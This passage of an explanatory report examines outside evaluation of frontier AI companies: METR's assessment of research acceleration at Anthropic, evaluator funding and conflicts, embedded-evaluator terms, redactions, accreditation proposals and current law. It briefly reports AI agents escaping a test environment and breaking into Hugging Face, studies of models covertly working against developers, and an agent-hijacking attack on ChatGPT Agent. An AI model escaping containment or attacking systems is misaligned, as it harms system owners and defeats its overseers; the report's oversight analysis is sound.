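None of these figures is precise enough to show whether the pace was just below or just above double. METR may also have used a slower baseline than Anthropic's policy requires. It compared recent progress with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy requires the faster of two baselines. A faster baseline would make the measured speedup smaller.

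Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was speaking for herself, thought the threshold had been crossed. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she compared METR's public findings with two of the policy's conditions, a doubling of the pace and a plausible link to AI, and judged that Anthropic appeared to meet both. She had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted report.

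Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by 15 July. That does not directly contradict Cotra, who wrote in November about evidence up to October. By METR's account, AI's contribution had grown in the meantime, and Anthropic had finished training stronger models.

McCandlish replied to METR's report the day it appeared. He wrote that many of its conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but "it's hard to say exactly how much". He did not say whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. He promised a report in the coming weeks with the company's own analysis and its position under the policy.

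Anthropic's position changed within about two weeks, according to its stock-market filings. On 26 October, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. It also removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

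A day earlier, however, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model, that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. It also thought the model was not close to replacing all of the company's research scientists and engineers, which is the other way to meet the threshold. Zinner points out that the card and the filing can both be right, because the card is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

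The filing largely settles whether Anthropic's threshold is met, but not whether the pace has doubled yet or, if it has, when. Cotra had relied on progress that METR had already measured, while Anthropic relied on forecasts. Anthropic did not name the future models, say how much acceleration it expected from them or give a date. METR had seen such forecasts during its assessment, but Anthropic's redactions prevented it from describing them.

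Cotra's larger concern was that the acceleration might compound, in which case a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. As a simplified example, suppose that progress which once took a year now takes 6 months, and that each further year's worth of progress takes half as long as the one before. The successive times are 6 months, 3 months, 1.5 months and so on, and their total never exceeds 12 months. If each year's worth instead takes 90 per cent as long as the one before, the company makes only about two years' worth of progress in the first year.

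The difference depends on whether a bottleneck slows the process down. METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, data or computing power would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it was not confident in its final assessment. Anthropic redacted the analysis of various bottlenecks from the public report.

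## Who chooses and pays the evaluators, and what follows from their findings?

Anthropic did not pay METR for its assessment of AI research, but it could still remove most of the key evidence from the public version. A company can influence an outside evaluator without paying it, because the company decides who gets access to an unreleased model, for how long, and often what they may publish. An evaluator who dislikes the terms can't get the same model from anyone else.

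AI companies can limit how much time outside evaluators have to test a model. NPR reported that OpenAI had agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and ended up with four days, while the AEF-1 standard says 20 are often necessary. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, said the companies "have all the bargaining power".

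An evaluator can refuse poor terms, but then the public may get no outside test, or one from an evaluator that asks for less. An evaluator that accepts them has a reason to avoid upsetting the company, because it will want to test the next model too. This incentive does not prove that any evaluator has softened a finding. METR publicly wrote that Anthropic's risk report understated how much AI development had accelerated, and it still works with the company. But readers cannot easily detect this pressure, because they never see the tests an evaluator decided not to ask for.

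Personal ties add to the problem. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. It now has a conflict of interest policy under which it weighs possible bias against the skills a project needs. Strict rules would exclude many of the best-qualified people, including METR's founder, Beth Barnes, who previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers.

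### Donations, taxes and fees

Evaluators with different sources of income face different pressures.

| | Main income | What companies provide | Main source of pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Donations | Unreleased models and free tokens | It needs companies to keep granting access, and donors to keep giving |
| Government institutes, such as AISI and CAISI | Taxes | Early access under voluntary agreements | Companies can withdraw access, and ministers may have economic or diplomatic aims |
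| Commercial evaluators, such as Accenture | Fees | Contracts, and sometimes other business | A harsh report could cost them a client |

METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Its funders include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and AISI, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. It does use large numbers of free tokens, and it acknowledged in a disclosure quoted by NPR that free use of the products and its work with unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies.

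Donors have recently been generous. In August 2026, METR's *Updates* announced around $71 million in commitments over the previous six months. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $22.7 million grant from the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving in October 2026, nearly three times the $8.5 million it gave Epoch in April 2025. Money may no longer be METR's main constraint. According to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, Barnes said that METR was struggling to hire enough researchers despite its fundraising.

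Evaluators that live on donations need not rely on the companies, but they can come to depend on a few donors. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards to the organisations that ran them and those organisations' funders. Developers ran 68 per cent of the evaluations themselves. A few outside groups appeared repeatedly, and developers funded some of them. The rest of the money was more concentrated among a few philanthropic, corporate and government sources than chance would explain. The study counted only disclosed evaluations and funding, so it may have missed confidential tests. Shared funders could lead several evaluators to study the same dangers and neglect others, even if their findings are correct.

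Fees are the most familiar source of conflicts of interest. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and overlooked signs of fraud. They add that evaluators may also own shares in an AI company or hope to work for one later.

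Accenture has a similar double role at Anthropic. In mid-September 2026, Anthropic announced that Accenture staff would work inside Anthropic as evaluators with employee-like access. Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to encourage businesses to adopt Anthropic's products. NPR noted that the two companies' press releases did not address the potential conflict. The arrangement could still produce good evaluations, but readers would need to know how Accenture separates the two kinds of work.

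### Promises to let evaluators in

In the autumn of 2026, several companies promised more outside scrutiny after AI agents attacked real systems that summer. In the best-known incident, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the improvement of AI capabilities and proposed embedding outside evaluators in the companies so that others could verify any slowdown. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that the evaluators at Anthropic would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge the same day.

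The voluntary document that company leaders signed at the White House later that month did not go as far. In it, they committed to work with an outside auditor or evaluator and to monitor their systems' capabilities and whether those systems follow human intentions. OpenAI calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NPR reported it as a sign that the government would not regulate for now. A company could therefore choose an evaluator, negotiate the terms and later withdraw without breaking any law.

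Anthropic put its pledge into practice on 15 October, when it announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal systems. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remained off limits. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of evaluator:

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator named |
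|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions | None |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 | METR |

According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic compared the scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. Unlike a bank, which cannot choose its government examiners or end their visit, Anthropic chose METR.

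OpenAI's agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire followed on 16 November. Six people from Apollo will spend four months inside the company investigating whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study models' internal workings during training. Most of this work concerns how models tend to behave and how well safeguards work, so OpenAI still needs outsiders to test dangerous capabilities.

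Several safety researchers thought the programme fell short of Altman's promise of "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would discourage anyone who wanted to report a problem without the company knowing.

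OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that it expected to deepen its relationships with evaluators, and that they could ask to speak to other employees. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi welcomed the choice of groups and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them, but judged that the programme did not meet Altman's pledge. That judgement is right on the published terms, though the access is still more than outside evaluators usually had a year earlier, and OpenAI calls this a first phase.

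### Who controls the report?

Publication terms have improved since METR's early work. When METR tested GPT-4 and Claude in 2023, it worked under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, according to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*. Under the October 2026 terms, Anthropic can't stop METR from publishing findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

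These terms came out of difficult negotiations. Reuters reported the same week that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more open. The day before the announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and that they disclose redactions and limits on access.

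Under Apollo's terms with OpenAI, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It may publish something it learned in conversation with an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a point, Apollo can report the refusal.

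Suppose an employee tells Apollo that managers ignored a warning from a monitoring system. Apollo can confirm the warning itself if it appears in the logs, but the managers' reaction may have left no record. If OpenAI then declined to confirm that reaction, readers would learn only that it had declined to confirm something and how this limited Apollo's conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against rumours, but it also gives the company the most control over the claims that are hardest to document.

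Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, objects to such redaction rights altogether. He told Krywko that a company that reserves them in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, expects redactions to be a political and commercial question, not a technical one. Both also worry that evaluators who share an office with a company's staff will come to see the staff as friends. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, published in Just Security, Aswad (2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

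Chiodo's position is too strict for dangerous capability evaluations, because a full report on a model's biological abilities might help someone use them. Commercial secrecy is a harder problem. Anthropic treats information about computing power and training as sensitive, but that information often explains why a capability is growing. METR ran into this problem in its assessment of AI research at Anthropic, and narrower redaction categories might not have changed much if they still covered training methods.

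When an evaluator discloses redactions, readers know that something is missing, and the evaluator can say how much it matters. In its May 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report, METR tried to mark which conclusions drew on non-public evidence, including five passages missing from the public version. Readers who know this can decide how far to trust METR, but they still cannot check its reasoning.

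*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes options ranging from keeping a review entirely secret, to announcing only its purpose and dates, to publishing its findings. Announcing a review without its findings protects secrets but gives the public little reassurance, because people outside the company can't tell whether the review was critical or favourable. A better compromise would be to give the full report to someone outside the company who has the power to act on it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests publishing a summary or redacted version and giving the full report to boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators.

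### Changing who picks and pays

Koivula and Tlaie propose that the companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. Each company might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. By their figures, leading companies each spend $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million. Six such companies would provide between $60 million and $300 million, compared with the $71 million that METR raised in six months.

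An independent nonprofit would run the fund, and evaluators would rotate between companies after a set period. A company could then no longer reward a lenient evaluator with more work, but it would still control access and could offer the fund's chosen evaluator four days of access and a restrictive contract. Rotation also requires several qualified groups in each subject, which is difficult when METR cannot fill its vacancies.

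Accreditation would address another weakness, that anyone can claim to be an evaluator. Brundage and colleagues want a programme with several grades of certification and an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw a firm's accreditation. They model this body on the US board that oversees the auditors of public companies, and the government would approve the new body's standards. They would also prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, require evaluators to disclose financial relationships, and impose a waiting period on people moving between companies and auditors.

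Their proposal also includes four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can provide. An audit covers a company's practices as well as its models.

| Level | What the audit can support | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Conclusions mainly about a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best current practice, recommended as a baseline for frontier AI |
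| AAL-2 | A broader view of the company's risks, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | Recommended soon for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Conclusions that take still less on trust | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Ruling out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The levels would stop companies from presenting a brief test and a months-long investigation as the same thing. Without them, a company could accurately advertise that an outsider had "audited" its model even if the outsider had relied on the company's own account of its safeguards. An insurer or a legislator could see from an AAL-1 label how little the auditor had checked. METR's work inside Anthropic probably goes beyond AAL-1, since METR can talk to staff and use internal systems, but Anthropic still withholds some information.

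Several contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* work for organisations that would carry out the audits it proposes, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They know the practical obstacles well, and they would benefit from a larger market for their work. The proposal's emphasis on independence safeguards counts in its favour, because many of those safeguards would restrict the contributors' own organisations.

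Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, develops this objection in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026). It warns that a badly designed assessment system might overlook the main ways AI causes harm, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

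An accredited evaluator might certify that a model scored below the limit on an approved biology test, even though the test no longer measured the danger. The company could then cite the certificate as evidence that the model was safe. Evaluators therefore need the freedom to choose their tests and to change them when more capable models make the old ones obsolete, as Brundage and colleagues recommend.

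### Do companies act on what outsiders find?

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examines what happened after outside evaluators published their findings. Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler collected 449 evaluation reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026. They identified 1,120 distinct findings and selected those that seemed to call for a response.

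| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard under developers' own frameworks | 211 |
| Findings that met the study's criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant findings with no specific, proportionate company response on the public record | 154 (86%) |

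A measure counted as a response only if the company documented it publicly and explicitly attributed it to the finding. It also had to be specific, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. By this standard, companies responded to 25 of the 179 significant findings. Governments and other policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, or 19 per cent, and only one case led to binding action.

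The study does not show that companies ignored 86 per cent of significant findings, because a company may fix a problem quietly, correct it before the evaluator publishes, or credit its own staff. If companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154 findings, 77 would remain unaddressed, or 43 per cent of the significant ones, but outsiders cannot tell what the true share is. This uncertainty is a weakness of the present system, since an evaluator's warning is much more useful if others can find out whether the company fixed the problem.

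Companies sometimes credit outside evaluators publicly. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (September 2025) described how CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. CAISI at first thought the flaws could not be exploited, but it then combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent, and the combination worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI presented the work as an example of outside testing that improved security. Such flaws are unusually easy to act on because they have a definite location and an engineer can check the repair, whereas there is no equally simple fix for a model that gives novices too much help with biology.

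Casper and colleagues compared AI evaluation with oversight in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They concluded that formal procedures for access, response, repair and follow-up could make companies' reactions more consistent. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) outlines one possible procedure. A company would document what it had done about a finding and justify it to both the verification organisation and its overseer. The evaluator would then retest the system and check whether the correction had caused related problems elsewhere. Each evaluation would also produce a public statement of its scope, overall result and limitations.

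*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* goes further, arguing that evaluations make sense only if the law requires outside audits and makes companies act on worrying results, and that work on evaluations distracts people from passing those laws. The Belfer figures support the first claim. The second is less convincing, because legislators need evidence of danger before they act and outside tests supply some of it. Voluntary tests have also influenced some decisions. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger protections in May 2025, it cited outside testers' impressions among its reasons.

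### Why Anthropic held back Mythos Preview

Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is the best-known case of a company limiting a model because of its capabilities. It is weaker evidence of outside influence than the Opus 4 decision, because Anthropic itself had judged the model's cyber abilities dangerous. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which has no cyber threshold, did not require the restriction.

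AISI's results, published the same month, supported Anthropic's judgement. GPT-5.5 did about as well in AISI's tests, but OpenAI released it more widely. This suggests that each company's own view of its safeguards, customers and risks mattered more to its release decision than AISI's results.

Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that Amodei has since listed the delay among the costly choices Anthropic made for safety. Zvi accepts that the choices were costly, but thinks other considerations forced the company to make several of them. The delay shows that a developer can hold back a model without a legal order, but not that it would do so if an outsider found the danger and the company disagreed.

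Anthropic has given its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports without waiting for managers to invite one. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the trust had not asked for one.

### What the law requires

In December 2026, most of the rules that apply to frontier developers required disclosure or relied on voluntary cooperation.

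| Rule | Status | Outside evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | In use since 2025; signing is voluntary | Signatories must use qualified independent evaluators, with exceptions |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed on 6 July 2026; audit duty begins on 1 January 2028 | Requires independent compliance audits and published summaries |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Requires disclosure only |
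| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Requires disclosure only |
| UK system | Voluntary | Companies may give AISI early access |
| White House Accord | Signed in September 2026; voluntary | Signatories pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator |

The EU's AI Act does not itself require outside evaluation. Companies that sign the Code of Practice agree to it, with two exceptions. A signatory does not need an outside evaluator if its model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already gone through the Code's process. It is also excused if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and failed to appoint one, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but unless regulators examine the terms companies offer, a company could avoid outside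 evaluation by offering terms that no good evaluator would accept.

Illinois has the firmest requirement. From 2028, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to commission independent audits of their compliance, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). An auditor might confirm that a company followed its procedures without running a new test of what its models can do. Because the developer commissions the audit, the law also leaves room for the conflict of interest that Koivula and Tlaie describe.

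California's and New York's laws require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. California's law, SB 53, also requires them to disclose how much they involved outside evaluators, but a company can comply by reporting that it involved none. A state may still be able to take enforcement action against a company that breaks a commitment it has published. In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reported.

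Britain relies on AI companies to cooperate with its evaluators. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in July 2026 that AISI already received early access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, and that legislation could eventually be part of the government's approach. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) points out that any law would have to settle whether evaluators test only the model or also the agent, with its tools, passwords and network access. Testing only the model could miss much of the danger.

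The United States has no federal requirement for outside evaluations. A proposed law, the FRONTIER Act, would create oversight independent of the AI companies. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) argues that the Act would also create a market for verification and draw experts out of the companies, which now employ most of them. More evaluators would ease the staff shortage, but if developers chose and paid their own auditors, oversight would still depend on the companies, which is the problem the law is meant to solve.

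Anthropic has shared its own draft bill with Congress. Zvi says it is stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, and objects that it would override significant parts of state law. Depending on its final wording, such a federal law could replace Illinois's audit requirement before the first audit takes place.
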